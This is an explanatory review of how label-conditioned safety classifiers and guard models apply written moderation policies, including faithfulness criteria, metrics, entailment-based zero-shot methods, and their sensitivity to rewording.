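# How Faithfully Label-Conditioned Classifiers Apply a New Safety Policy Written in Natural Language

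## What is a label-conditioned classifier, and what counts as applying a policy faithfully?

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to categories. Online platforms use classifiers to find posts that break their rules, and companies that run chatbots use them to screen what users type and what the chatbot answers. A model trained for this work is called a guard model. Older classifiers learn a fixed set of categories in training. A label-conditioned classifier instead receives the category as input, along with the text to judge. The category can be given as a label name, a description of the label or a whole written policy, and the classifier outputs whether the text falls under it.

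Label-conditioned classifiers are attractive for safety work because an operator can change the rules by editing a paragraph of English instead of collecting new examples and retraining. Whether the verdicts then follow the edited text has to be tested.

### Categories in the weights and categories in the input

An ordinary classifier with ten categories has ten numbered outputs. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, pointed out that conventional training converts label names into indices, so the classifier doesn't use the names' meaning. It learns "harassment" only from the examples that annotators gave that label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the same arrangement in moderation. People label thousands of examples according to a policy, and training fits a boundary between the safe ones and the unsafe ones. The policy itself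 is not an input to the classifier, so changing the policy requires retraining.

The announcement also mentions a video-gaming forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. Suppose such a forum starts with the policy "Posts must not discuss cheating software" and later loosens it to "Posts must not link to cheating software; discussing it is allowed". The forum would have to relabel its examples and retrain an ordinary classifier, but it could update a label-conditioned classifier by pasting in the new policy.

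Putting the policy in the input doesn't guarantee that editing it will have the intended effect. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) audited eight language-model systems on posts containing reclaimed slurs and found that only those with their policy in the prompt could be steered at all. Even in those systems, explicit definitions changed the justifications more than the decisions.

### The main designs

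Yin and colleagues treat classification as a test of entailment. A text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis) if a reader would infer the statement from the text. Here the premise is the post, and a template turns the label into a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports". The label applies if the model judges that the post entails the hypothesis. The forum's new rule might become "this post links to cheating software". Because the model learns entailment from general datasets, it needs no examples of the label, which is what "zero-shot" means here. The usual version runs the model once per label. *SCX Router* (2026) notes that reading each text–label pair together gives strong interaction between the two, but the computation grows with the number of labels. Preparing the label representations in advance reduces the computation but loses much of that interaction.

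Small encoders avoid the repeated passes by reading the labels and the text together. An encoder is a language model that turns text into vectors instead of writing more text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) is one such encoder, with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a single sequence: the task names, then the candidate labels with a special marker before each, then the text to moderate. Every position can draw on every other, so the vector at a label's marker reflects both the label's wording and the text. A small shared network converts each marker's vector into a score, and where several labels can apply at once, GLiGuard reports those that score at least 0.5. On nine safety benchmarks, it performed almost as well as guards 23 to 90 times its size. But at run time an operator can only combine tasks and labels that the model supports. Zaratiana and colleagues leave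 tests on other sets of labels to future work, so the gaming forum can't tell from the benchmark results whether a label of its own would work.

Google's guard models in *ShieldGemma* (2024) score one policy per request. The prompt contains the user's message, a single principle (for instance a definition of hate speech) and the question whether the message violates it. Training teaches the model to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No", and the score comes from the log-likelihoods $LL$ that the model assigns to those two words:

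$$\frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T)+\alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T)+\exp(LL(\text{No})/T)+2\alpha}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, and a larger $\alpha$ moves the score closer to one half. Google set $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$ in its evaluation, so the score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.75. To get an overall verdict across several harm types, Google took the highest of the separate scores. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) applies the same formula to images, again with one policy per request.

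A prompt can instead hold the whole list of categories. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on about 10,500 labelled prompts and responses, three quarters of their dataset, and kept the rest for evaluation. The prompt gives numbered categories, each with a description of what is and isn't acceptable, followed by the conversation. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the violated categories. The probability of the first word serves as a score. Inan and colleagues wanted the model to judge only by the listed categories, so in some training examples they deleted every violated category from the prompt and changed the answer to "safe". This teaches the model that it matters whether a category is listed. It does less to teach the model to follow where a description draws the line, since the deletions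 leave the remaining descriptions unchanged. The forum's edit keeps cheating software on the list and changes only where that line falls.

The most flexible design takes an entire policy document and reasons over it before answering. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has downloadable weights and comes in sizes of 120 and 20 billion parameters, takes a policy and some content, then writes out its reasoning and a verdict. The policy is ordinary text, so one party can write it for another to use. For example, OpenAI published ready-made teen-safety policies as prompts for the model in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that supplied several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every label matched. The larger model got 46.3%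 of items right, compared with 32.5% for the general instruction-following model from which OpenAI trained it. Training on policy reasoning evidently helps, but the larger model still got at least one label wrong on more than half the items. The written reasoning is also an imperfect check, since OpenAI warns that it can contain language that doesn't reflect the policy supplied.

Some guards mix these approaches. *Shieldstral*, a 3-billion-parameter model, takes the full policy as an instruction and then answers a question about it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied the social network Bluesky's policy by calling Shieldstral ten times per post, once for each harm label, with the whole policy in every prompt.

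A guard with an editable prompt was not necessarily trained to apply new policies. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both have category definitions in their prompts, but Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, class them among the guards built around a fixed set of risk categories. Such models are fixed-taxonomy guards. Models like gpt-oss-safeguard, which developers trained to accept an operator's own rules, are policy-configurable guards.

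### What faithfulness requires

The classifier's verdict on content $x$ under policy $P$ is $f(x,P)$, and the correct verdict is $y(x,P)$, with 1 for a violation and 0 for no violation. The correct verdict depends on both the content and the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for images, describing acceptability as a relation between the image and the policy in force rather than a property of the image alone.

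Now let an operator replace $P$ with $P'$. A faithful classifier meets two conditions:

- **Responsiveness.** If $y(x,P) \neq y(x,P')$, then $f(x,P) \neq f(x,P')$, and the change goes in the right direction.
- **Stability.** If $P'$ only rephrases $P$, then $f(x,P) = f(x,P')$ for every $x$.

The clause about direction is needed because a classifier could be wrong under the old policy, change its verdict, and be wrong under the new one. A real edit will also leave the correct verdict unchanged on many items, and the classifier's verdict on those items should not change either. Three posts on the gaming forum show the possible outcomes.

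| Post | Old policy: no discussion of cheating software | New policy: no links to it |
|---|---|---|
| "Free aimbot, download here", with a link | Violation | Violation |
| "Does the aimbot still work since the patch?" | Violation | Allowed |
| "Which graphics card handles the new map?" | Allowed | Allowed |

Only the question about the patch is a changed case, meaning its correct verdict differs between the two policies. A faithful classifier flags it under the old policy and passes it under the new one, while its verdict on each of the other two posts stays the same. If the forum had only reworded its old rule as "Discussion of cheating software is prohibited", none of the three verdicts should have changed.

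In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) use nearly the same two conditions for language models that judge whether AI agents behaved safely. They note that each condition is needed because a judge could meet the other trivially. For example, a judge that ignores the policy is perfectly stable under rewording but fails when a strict policy is replaced with a lenient one.

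To confirm that each rewrite only rephrased the rule, three annotators in Weng and colleagues' study checked it for changes in force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default and implied threshold. Moving an exception into its own section passes this check, but replacing "must not" with "should avoid" fails because it weakens the rule. The judges sometimes returned different verdicts on identical prompts, so Weng and colleagues measured that rate separately and subtracted it before attributing changed verdicts to the wording.

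The correct verdict $y(x,P)$ also needs a source. Song and colleagues had models record facts about each image, such as whether a weapon is real or whether the setting is medical, and then computed the verdict by applying an executable rule to those facts. For the forum, the rule would need two facts about each post: whether it discusses cheating software and whether it links to any. Plain-language policies are rarely this clear-cut. A post that tells readers exactly what to type into a search engine to find the aimbot contains no link but serves much the same purpose. Reasonable moderators could disagree about that post, so a classifier that gives inconsistent verdicts on it hasn't obviously failed. The definition applies to items on which competent readers of the policy agree.

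*Jev-Guard* (2026) shows that two outputs of the same model can meet different conditions. The test edited rules on matters such as data retention and storage region, without retraining the model, and scored 30 targets whose correct verdict changed and 30 controls whose correct verdict didn't. The output that chooses between "compliant" and "violation" was right on all 30 controls, but on both versions of only 21 targets. The separate safety output was right on all 30 targets and on 24 controls; the six misses were lawful 14-day retention actions that it kept marking unsafe. An operator who read only the first output would conclude that the model under-reacts to edits, even though the safety output followed every edit that changed the correct verdict.

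### Precision, recall, F1, AUROC and the threshold

Most of these designs produce a score before a verdict. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the task as estimating the probability that content violates a policy, then flagging the content if that probability is above a threshold. The usual metrics describe either the flags or the scores.

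Suppose a classifier scores 100 forum posts under the new policy. Ten link to cheating software, which violates the policy. Ten discuss it without linking, and 80 are about something else. The classifier gives eight of the linking posts a score of 0.9 and the other two 0.6. Of the posts that only discuss cheating, three get 0.7 and seven get 0.4. The other 80 posts get 0.1.

With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 13 posts, of which ten are violations. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 10/13, or 0.77. Recall, the share of violations flagged, is 10/10. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall} / (\text{precision} + \text{recall})$, which comes to 0.87. With a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags only the eight highest-scoring posts. Precision rises to 1, recall falls to 0.8, and F1 is 0.89. The forum would still have to decide whether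 two missed links are worse than three wrongly removed questions, because F1 doesn't measure how much each kind of error matters to the forum.

AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a random violation scores higher than a random non-violation, with 0.5 as chance. Here the violation scores higher in 894 of the 10 × 90 = 900 possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.99. In the other six pairs, one of the two links at 0.6 is matched with one of the three discussions at 0.7. A high AUROC means that some threshold separates most violations from most other posts, but the operator may not have picked that threshold. *ShieldGemma* reports "optimal" F1, which is F1 at the best threshold for the test data. A forum that has just rewritten its policy and has no posts labelled under the new version can't work out its best threshold this way.

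### Why accuracy under one policy shows neither property

Accuracy under $P$ is the share of test items for which $f(x,P)=y(x,P)$. Because this calculation holds the policy fixed, a function $g(x)$ that ignores the policy scores 100% if it agrees with $y(x,P)$ on every test item.

Suppose a second classifier gives 0.9 to every post that mentions cheating software and 0.1 to every other post, whatever policy is in the prompt. Under the forum's old policy, it scores perfectly on every metric above. Under the new policy, it still flags the same 20 posts and is wrong on all ten changed cases. Precision drops to 0.5 and F1 to 0.67, but accuracy is 90%, recall is 1 and AUROC, counting ties as half, is 0.94. Testing on the old policy couldn't have revealed this failure. It also couldn't have revealed instability under rewording, because the test used only one wording.

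A classifier shows rule blindness when its verdict stays the same after someone deletes or replaces the governing rule. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) found this failure in many verdicts of one guard model. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026) concludes that accuracy on the labelled cases in a compliance benchmark cannot show whether the rule or the content of the case produced the verdict.

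Song and colleagues measured how far a classifier's ordinary scores can diverge from its responsiveness to the policy. Their benchmark shows the same image under several policies, and 262 of its 265 images are acceptable under some and violations under others. Alongside F1, they report a paired score that gives credit only when the model labels an image correctly both under a policy that allows it and under one that prohibits it. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised image guard, had an average F1 of 59.2, slightly above the 57.8 of OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4. On the paired score, the guard got 3.2 and GPT-5.4 got 45.5. This is partly because a classifier can get a high F1 without using the policy. Where half the items are violations, a classifier that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and therefore an F1 of 0.67. The guard's accuracy of 52.2% is close to the 50% that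 flagging everything would give in that case.

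## How well does entailment classification handle labels it was not trained on?

The first entailment classifiers, from 2019, handled new labels much better than chance but were far from reliable. They did best with labels whose words often appear in the text. Newer models score higher on average. The few results on new safety categories are mixed, and most concern category names rather than rules with conditions.

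### From a label to a verdict

Yin and colleagues wrote one template for each kind of label. For topics it was "this text is about ?", for emotions "this text expresses ?", and for reports from disaster areas "the people there need ?". Putting "shelter" into the last template gives the hypothesis "the people there need shelter". The entailment model returns one probability per label, which the classifier then has to turn into a verdict.

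Single-label scoring returns the label with the highest probability. Multi-label scoring returns every label whose probability reaches a threshold, which may be several labels or none. Single-label scoring often also rescales the scores so that they add up to 1. If $p_i$ is the entailment probability for label $i$, its share is

$$s_i=\frac{p_i/(1-p_i)}{\sum_j p_j/(1-p_j)}$$

Suppose the gaming forum checks two posts against three topic labels. One post reads "Free aimbot, download here. Works with Tuesday's patch." The other reads "Anyone want pizza after the tournament?" With some invented probabilities, the scores might look like this:

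| "This text is about …" | Aimbot post: probability | Aimbot post: share | Pizza post: probability | Pizza post: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheating software | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| game updates | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| hardware | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

With a threshold of 0.5, multi-label scoring gives the aimbot post two labels and the pizza post none. Single-label scoring gives both posts only the label "cheating software", because it always picks the highest-scoring of the three labels. The pizza post's share of 0.54 looks moderately confident, although the model's probability for that hypothesis was 0.12. Most forum posts break no rule, so single-label scoring needs an extra "none" option to be usable there.

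A label's share also depends on the other labels in the list. If the forum deletes the label "game updates", the pizza post's share for "cheating software" rises from 0.54 to 0.82.

### The 2019 results

Yin and colleagues used three datasets. The topic set contains questions from Yahoo Answers in ten categories. The emotion set has 16,000 test texts, including tweets and fairy tales, with nine emotions plus "none". The situation set has 5,956 texts and 11 kinds of need or problem, such as water supply or terrorism, plus "none". Only the situation set allows several labels per text. They made each classifier by fine-tuning BERT, an encoder that is small by today's standards, on one of three entailment datasets (MNLI, RTE or FEVER).

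In the partly unseen test, the classifier got labelled examples for about half the labels, then chose among all of them. Because training favours the labels it covers, a seen label had to outscore an unseen one by 0.05 to be chosen. On topics, in the first of two splits, the MNLI model reached 70.9% accuracy on seen labels and 52.1% on unseen ones, while BERT without entailment training reached 72.6% and 44.3%. Entailment training therefore improved accuracy on unseen labels by 7.8 points and lowered it on seen labels by 1.7, but a gap of almost 19 points remained between the two. This result is somewhat generous because the development set that Yin and colleagues used to choose the 0.05 margin contained examples of the supposedly unseen labels, as Ma, Yao and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Issues with Entailment-based Zero-shot Text Classification*.

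The fully unseen test gave the classifier no labelled examples for the task. The first three rows below combine the three entailment models. The topic column shows accuracy, and the others show F1 averaged over labels, weighted by frequency.

| Method | Topic | Emotion | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, label names | 48.4 | 18.3 | 38.3 |
| Entailment, dictionary definitions | 26.0 | 9.0 | 14.4 |
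| Entailment, names and definitions | 45.7 | 25.2 | 38.0 |
| BERT trained on Wikipedia categories | 52.1 | 21.2 | 27.7 |
| Most common label every time | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 |

The 2019 models did much worse with only a label's definition than with its name, which is a bad sign for a method that is supposed to apply written rules. The definitions came from WordNet, a lexical database, so "sports" became "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". A question about basketball fits that definition but probably shares none of its words. Policy authors write definitions for the job at hand, so these results don't show that a policy's definitions would fail.

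Individual labels followed a similar pattern. The combined model did well on "water", "shelter" and "food" and badly on "evacuation", "infrastructure" and "regime change". Yin and colleagues attribute this to the second group being too abstract, while the first consists of common words that a system can match to the text. Labels in the first group were also more frequent in the data. Texts about emotions rarely contain a word that matches the label. For example, the correct label for "when my brother was very late in arriving home from work", a text in the emotion set, is "fear".

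### Was it entailment or word matching?

Ma and colleagues reran the released models and added three datasets: news topics (AG's News), film review sentiment (SST-2) and voice assistant commands (Snips). They also tested BERT without entailment training. BERT's original training included predicting whether one sentence follows another in a document, and they used that prediction to score each label.

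Surprisingly, raw BERT with the label sentence placed first beat the best entailment models on Yahoo topics (53.1% against 49.1%), sentiment (79.7% against 71.7%) and commands (81.3% against 77.6%). The two approaches tied on news topics at 78.3%. Entailment training did better only on emotions (24.7 against 16.1) and situations (37.2 against 19.9), where every score was low. Part of the advantage on situations came from recognising "none", the most common answer in that dataset. The winning model did this best, while raw BERT assigned six or more labels to the average text.

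The results also varied a lot between training runs. Ma and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI five times with different random seeds and settings. All five models had entailment accuracies between 90.0% and 90.8%, but their scores ranged from 26.9% to 50.2% on Yahoo topics and from 50.0% to 77.7% on news topics. Scores on sentiment and emotion varied by less than five points. An operator who downloads one such model cannot tell from its entailment accuracy how well it will classify topics.

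Using labelled examples from half of the topics to choose between versions of a model made results on the other half steadier. They ranged from 44.2% to 51.7% for Yahoo and from 69.6% to 77.4% for news. But this requires labelled examples from the target domain, which entailment classification was meant to make unnecessary.

To find out what the models relied on, Ma and colleagues scrambled the word order of the inputs. A model that works out whether one sentence follows from another should do much worse on scrambled sentences. On news topics, the three entailment models scored 0.3 to 2.7 points higher after scrambling and kept 85% to 91% of their predictions. This is limited evidence against the models, because the task doesn't need word order, and a person could also sort scrambled news stories into sport and business. On sentiment, where "not" has to attach to the right word, accuracy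 fell by 9.5 points for the FEVER model and 6.4 for the MNLI model. The RTE model's accuracy on sentiment didn't fall, but it was 52.5% to begin with, about the same as guessing.

Some individual errors are easier to interpret. The FEVER model gave a probability of 0.14 that "rate current essay a zero" entails "i want to rate a book". Changing "zero" to "one" raised the probability to 0.63. In FEVER's training pairs, "zero" appears 407 times with refuted claims and 122 times with supported ones, so the model had probably learned to treat the word as a sign of non-entailment.

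An error with a different cause occurred when a user asked for "a reservation in tn somewhere nearby for a party of 4". The correct label was booking a restaurant, but the MNLI model gave "i want to book a restaurant" a probability of 0.01 and "i want to book a place" 0.92. The model judged entailment correctly, since the request never mentions food, but the classification was wrong because the people who labelled the data filled in what the user most likely meant. Better entailment models wouldn't fix such errors and might make them more common.

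Ma and colleagues tried to make the models less dependent on shared words. Three known methods raised accuracy from 53.0% to between 64.5% and 67.3% on HANS, a test in which many sentence pairs share words without one entailing the other. But classification didn't improve overall. All three methods lowered accuracy on Yahoo and news topics, and the gains on situations started from a very low score.

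### Universal classifiers and the current state of the method

*LIME* (2022) found that self-training on the target data removed much of the instability. In self-training, a model learns from its own labels on unlabelled texts. This suits a project with a fixed set of labels, but an operator who edits a rule would have to retrain the classifier.

In *Building Efficient Universal Classifiers with Natural Language Inference*, Laurer, van Atteveldt and colleagues (2023) tried to build one model that would work on any label. They combined about 885,000 entailment pairs with 51,731 texts from 28 classification datasets, including datasets for sentiment, topics, toxicity and spam. They paired each text with a hypothesis stating its correct label, then added a second copy of the text with a randomly chosen wrong label. Without the second copy, the model could learn that label hypotheses are always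 true.

To measure performance on new tasks, Laurer and colleagues trained 28 more models, leaving a different one of the 28 datasets out of each, and tested each model on the dataset left out. On average, these models performed 9.4% better than a model trained only on entailment data, though the extra training lowered performance on a few datasets.

However, a model tested on a held-out dataset may have been trained on closely related labels. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) reuses part of the same collection and lists separate datasets for toxic, insulting, obscene and threatening Wikipedia comments. A model that wasn't trained on the insult dataset was probably still trained on the ones for obscenity and threats. Testing on the insult dataset is therefore fair for an operator adding a category close to existing ones, but it probably overestimates how well the model would handle a new rule about cheating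 software.

Aarab's benchmark is the best recent evidence on how well entailment classifiers perform. It scores 38 models on 22 datasets by macro F1, which weights every class equally. The best entailment classifier averaged 0.60, with 0.90 on sentiment, 0.50 on topics, 0.45 on intents and 0.42 on emotions. The topic group includes the Wikipedia toxicity datasets. The best model overall, at 0.72, was an 8-billion-parameter reranker, a type of model built to sort search results by relevance. Here it treats the text as the query and the label descriptions as the documents to rank. General instruction-following models reached 0.67, but Aarab tested none above 12 billion parameters, so the benchmark doesn't cover the strongest current models. Some models may also have seen these public datasets in pretraining.

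Studies differ on whether improving entailment improves classification. *A weakly supervised textual entailment approach to zero-shot text classification* (2023) reports that the two are not linearly correlated and that longer training could hurt classification while the model was still learning. Aarab found an almost linear relationship among entailment classifiers. Both findings could be true, because Aarab compared models with different encoders and sizes, and a stronger encoder may well help with both tasks. Among near-identical models, such as the five runs by Ma and colleagues, entailment accuracy is a very poor predictor of how well a model will classify.

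### Joint encoders and new safety categories

*GLiClass* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate pass for every label by adapting GLiNER, a model that finds names and other entities in text. Like GLiGuard, GLiClass processes the text and all the candidate labels together, but it scores each label by how well its vector fits the text's vector. The labels can then also interact with each other (*Chinese-Jev*, 2026), so adding or removing one label when editing a policy may change the scores of the others, even with multi-label scoring. A pairwise entailment model scores each label separately, so its multi-label verdicts can't shift in this way.

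In *GLiNER Guard*, Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) tested such encoders on safety classification before and after safety training. (Their own model, GLiGuard for short, is unrelated to the GLiGuard of Zaratiana and colleagues.) Without safety training, GLiClass, a general label-conditioned encoder with 150 million parameters, averaged an F1 of 64.9 on five safety test sets, compared with 83.3 for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. This suggests that GLiClass has a fair ability to apply safety labels it wasn't built for, although its F1 was only 37.1 on the multilingual set of chatbot replies.

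Safety training raised these scores but could leave a model unable to use other labels. Minko and colleagues checked this with Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions with 77 possible intents:

| Model | Average safety F1 | Banking77 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER2, no safety training | 66.6 | 70% |
| GLiNER Guard Omni, built from GLiNER2 | 76.9 | 59% |
| GLiNER Guard, compact, labels and text read together | 73.8 | 8% |
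| GLiNER Guard, compact, labels and text read separately | 74.3 | 1% |

Random guessing would score about 1%. The compact models accept any label as input and do well on safety benchmarks, but they barely use the meaning of an unfamiliar label, probably because they didn't start from GLiNER2 and never learned to interpret labels in general. Omni started from GLiNER2 and kept most of that ability. Banking questions aren't safety categories, and a new safety label would be closer to the training data, but an operator couldn't have predicted the difference between these models from their safety scores.

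The most direct evidence on safety categories comes from *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026), which compares two Opir models with GLiGuard and GLiNER Guard Omni on 17 sets of safety categories. The Opir safety models are built on GLiClass and trained with a taxonomy of 996 labels. The larger one had the best average accuracy, 54.3%, compared with 40.7% for Omni and 39.9% for GLiGuard.

Some of these categories were not new to Opir, whose training data included parts of the WildGuard and Aegis datasets. It scored 83.4% on WildGuard's prompt categories and 62.8% on Aegis's. It scored 40.6% on BeaverTails and 48.4% on SafeRLHF, neither of which is listed in the description of its training data. Novelty can't fully explain the gap, because the sets also differ in number of categories and difficulty. Opir scored 91.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, which isn't listed in that description either.

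For comparison, GLiGuard was trained on texts from WildGuard, but Zaratiana and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the unsafe ones into 14 harm categories of their own. GLiGuard scored 39.1% on WildGuard's categories. Familiar texts evidently weren't enough when the categories changed, though a cleaner test would hold the texts fixed and vary only the rule.

The instability that Ma and colleagues found in 2021 also seems to persist. On the specific behaviours listed in JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the larger Opir model scored 25.8% and the multilingual one 71.2%, even though the larger model is better on average and both were trained on the same taxonomy. An operator who chose by average accuracy would have picked the worse model for these labels.

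Setting thresholds is another problem. Knowledgator's *Opir-edge*, the documentation for the smallest Opir model, advises operators to set a separate threshold for each risk category, which requires labelled examples, and warns that benchmark thresholds may not suit real traffic.

### Why a topic is easier than a rule

Most of the labels in these tests name a subject, a feeling or a type of harm. A safety rule usually does more. Consider "Posts must not give instructions for modifying weapons, unless for licensed training". A post breaks this rule if it is about weapons ($T$), gives instructions ($I$) and does not fall under the exception ($E$):

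$$V = T \land I \land \lnot E$$

The label "about weapons" covers only $T$. All four of these invented posts would get it, but only two break the rule.

| Post | Gives instructions | Licensed training | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum has a new room of antique rifles." | No | No | No |
| "Here is how to convert the rifle to automatic fire: …" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Handout for the licensed armourers' course: how to convert the rifle to automatic fire: …" | Yes | Yes | No |
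| "You don't have to be a licensed armourer. Here is how to convert the rifle to automatic fire: …" | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two posts share nearly all their important words, including "licensed" and "armourer", so a classifier that matches words has little basis for telling them apart. The rule also doesn't say whether "weapons" includes weapons in games. The classifier would have to work this out on a gaming forum, where most posts about modifying rifles concern rifles in a game.

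GLiGuard has trouble even with the step from $T$ to $I$. Its category for violence and weapons covers content that "promotes, glorifies, or provides instructions" for violent acts or weapon use, so whether a text qualifies depends on what it does with its subject. But in their error analysis, Zaratiana and colleagues found that GLiGuard flagged "Like a gun?" as violence and "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially" as non-violent crime. They concluded that it reacts to trigger words and mistakes mentions of a sensitive subject for endorsements of harm. On the replies in XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless texts that look harmful, GLiGuard's F1 was 74.3, compared with 94.7 for WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard.

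Some of GLiGuard's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the benchmarks. One benchmark labels "I need a hit man. Can you find me one?" as safe. The errors with trigger words remain even when those cases are excluded.

Exceptions cause a problem specific to entailment. Entailment datasets distinguish hypotheses that the text contradicts from those it leaves open, but zero-shot classifiers usually merge the two into "not entailed". Suppose the forum writes the whole rule as one hypothesis: "this text gives instructions for modifying weapons and is not for licensed training". The second post in the table never mentions training, so strictly it doesn't entail the second half of the hypothesis, just as the request for a table for four didn't entail "restaurant". A model that is good at entailment should let the post through, even though it is the clearest violation of the four.

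The forum could instead test "this text gives instructions for modifying weapons" and "this text is for licensed training" separately, and flag a post when the first holds and the second doesn't. A post that doesn't mention training then falls outside the exception, as intended. But errors add up. If a rule needs three such judgements, each right 90% of the time with independent errors, all three are right only 73% of the time. The forum must also decide what counts as evidence for the exception, since anyone can put "for the licensed armourers' course" at the top of a post. An entailment model can detect this claim but can't verify that the course exists.

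## How much does the wording of a label or policy change the verdict?

Rewording a label or policy without changing its meaning can shift a classifier's accuracy by several points, or by more than ten in small entailment models. Larger models are steadier but still change some verdicts. Many of the rewordings researchers tested also changed what the rule covers, so some of the sensitivity they report is not a fault.

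### Rewording and adding information

The gaming forum's new rule is "Posts must not link to cheating software; discussing it is allowed". The forum could edit it in several ways:

| Edit | Example | Should verdicts change? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Links to cheating software are prohibited; discussion of it is permitted." | No |
| Clause order | "Discussing cheating software is allowed; posts must not link to it." | No |
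| Definition | Add "Cheating software includes macros that reload a weapon automatically." | Only where the old text was unclear |
| Exception | Add "Links are allowed on the anti-cheat developers' board." | Yes, for links on that board |

Reformatting the rule as a bulleted list would also keep its meaning. The definition is a less obvious case because readers could reasonably disagree about whether the old rule covered a link to a reloading macro, and the definition settles that. The verdict on a link to an aimbot should stay the same.

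For the first two edits, the natural measure is the share of verdicts that stay the same. Most studies instead report accuracy or F1 for each wording. If accuracy moves by five points, at least 5% of the verdicts changed, but the share could be much higher because verdicts that become correct offset those that become wrong.

### Templates and synonyms

Goldzycher and Schneider (2022), in *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection*, tested many wordings of the same hypothesis on one entailment model, a version of BART trained on MNLI. They built every possible grammatical sentence from a few parts, such as "that" or "this text", "is" or "contains", and "hateful" or "hate speech". They tested these wordings on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short constructed examples, 68.8% of which are hateful.

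The wording "That contains hate speech" reached 79.4% accuracy, ahead of the 76.6% that HateCheck reported for Google's Perspective, a commercial system. "That example is hate speech" and "That is hateful" both got 66.6%, which is worse than calling everything hateful. The average across wordings was 75.1%. An operator without labelled examples could not have told the good wordings from the bad ones.

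The wording that worked best uses "contains", although "is" describes HateCheck's rule more accurately. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it contains hate speech, but HateCheck counts such posts as non-hateful.

Ghilene, Niaouri and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Socially Unacceptable Discourse with Zero-shot Learning*, varied only the verb in "this text contains hate speech", with other labels such as "offensive" in place of "hate" where a dataset used them. They tried 19 verbs with four entailment models on 12 datasets of social media posts. Some of the average F1 scores were:

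| Verb | RoBERTa | BART | mDeBERTa | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| contains | 45.7 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 40.9 |
| has | 41.1 | 32.5 | 12.9 | 39.3 |
| discusses | 34.8 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 34.5 |
| supports | 22.6 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 31.9 |
| Range over all 19 verbs | 22.6–45.7 | 27.6–44.4 | 12.9–38.9 | 28.6–40.9 |

The full ranges overstate the effect of rewording because some of the wordings differ in meaning. For example, a news report can discuss hate speech without supporting it. But switching between "contains" and "has", which mean the same thing here, changed mDeBERTa's score by 17.6 points.

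No verb worked well for every model. "Contains" was the best of the 19 for RoBERTa and the worst for BART, while "supports" was the best for BART and the worst for RoBERTa. Yet Goldzycher and Schneider's best sentence for the same BART model used "contains". The two studies used different data, and Ghilene and colleagues had the model choose among several labels instead of answering yes or no. The best template in one comparison may not be the best in another, even with the same model.

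*Near-Zero-Shot Suggestion Mining with a Little Help from WordNet* (2021) found the same problem with label names in detecting texts that make a suggestion. Labels tuned on one part of a competition scored close to random guessing on the other part, where a different set of labels did much better.

General instruction-following models are also sensitive to label names. Mu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model on six social media tasks, such as detecting complaints or hate speech, in *Navigating Prompt Complexity for Zero-Shot Classification*. They replaced class names with synonyms and also tried longer prompts. Accuracy and F1 varied by more than 10% between prompting strategies. Random variation explains little of this, because when they ran one prompt five times, LLaMA's answers were identical and GPT-3.5's were about 99% the same.

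However, replacing a word with a synonym can change what a policy means. Mu and colleagues replaced "offensive" with "hateful", "toxic" and "abusive", but a crude joke can be offensive without being any of the three, so a moderator who applied each word carefully would also change some verdicts. Taking a majority vote over the synonyms improved both performance and robustness, but it requires several runs per post and combines several slightly different rules.

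### Adding a description to a label

Adding a description to a label often doesn't help entailment models, even though it spells out what the operator means instead of leaving the model to infer it. Two of the three models that Yin and colleagues tested mostly did better with a label's name alone than with a dictionary definition added. *Near-Zero-Shot Suggestion Mining* likewise found no reliable benefit from definitions.

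In *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification*, Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel (2023) trained RoBERTa, an encoder that can fill in a missing word, on label descriptions instead of putting the descriptions in the prompt. They added a pattern to each text, such as "Question: What is the topic of this newsgroup? Answer:" followed by a blank, and chose the label word with the highest predicted probability of filling the blank.

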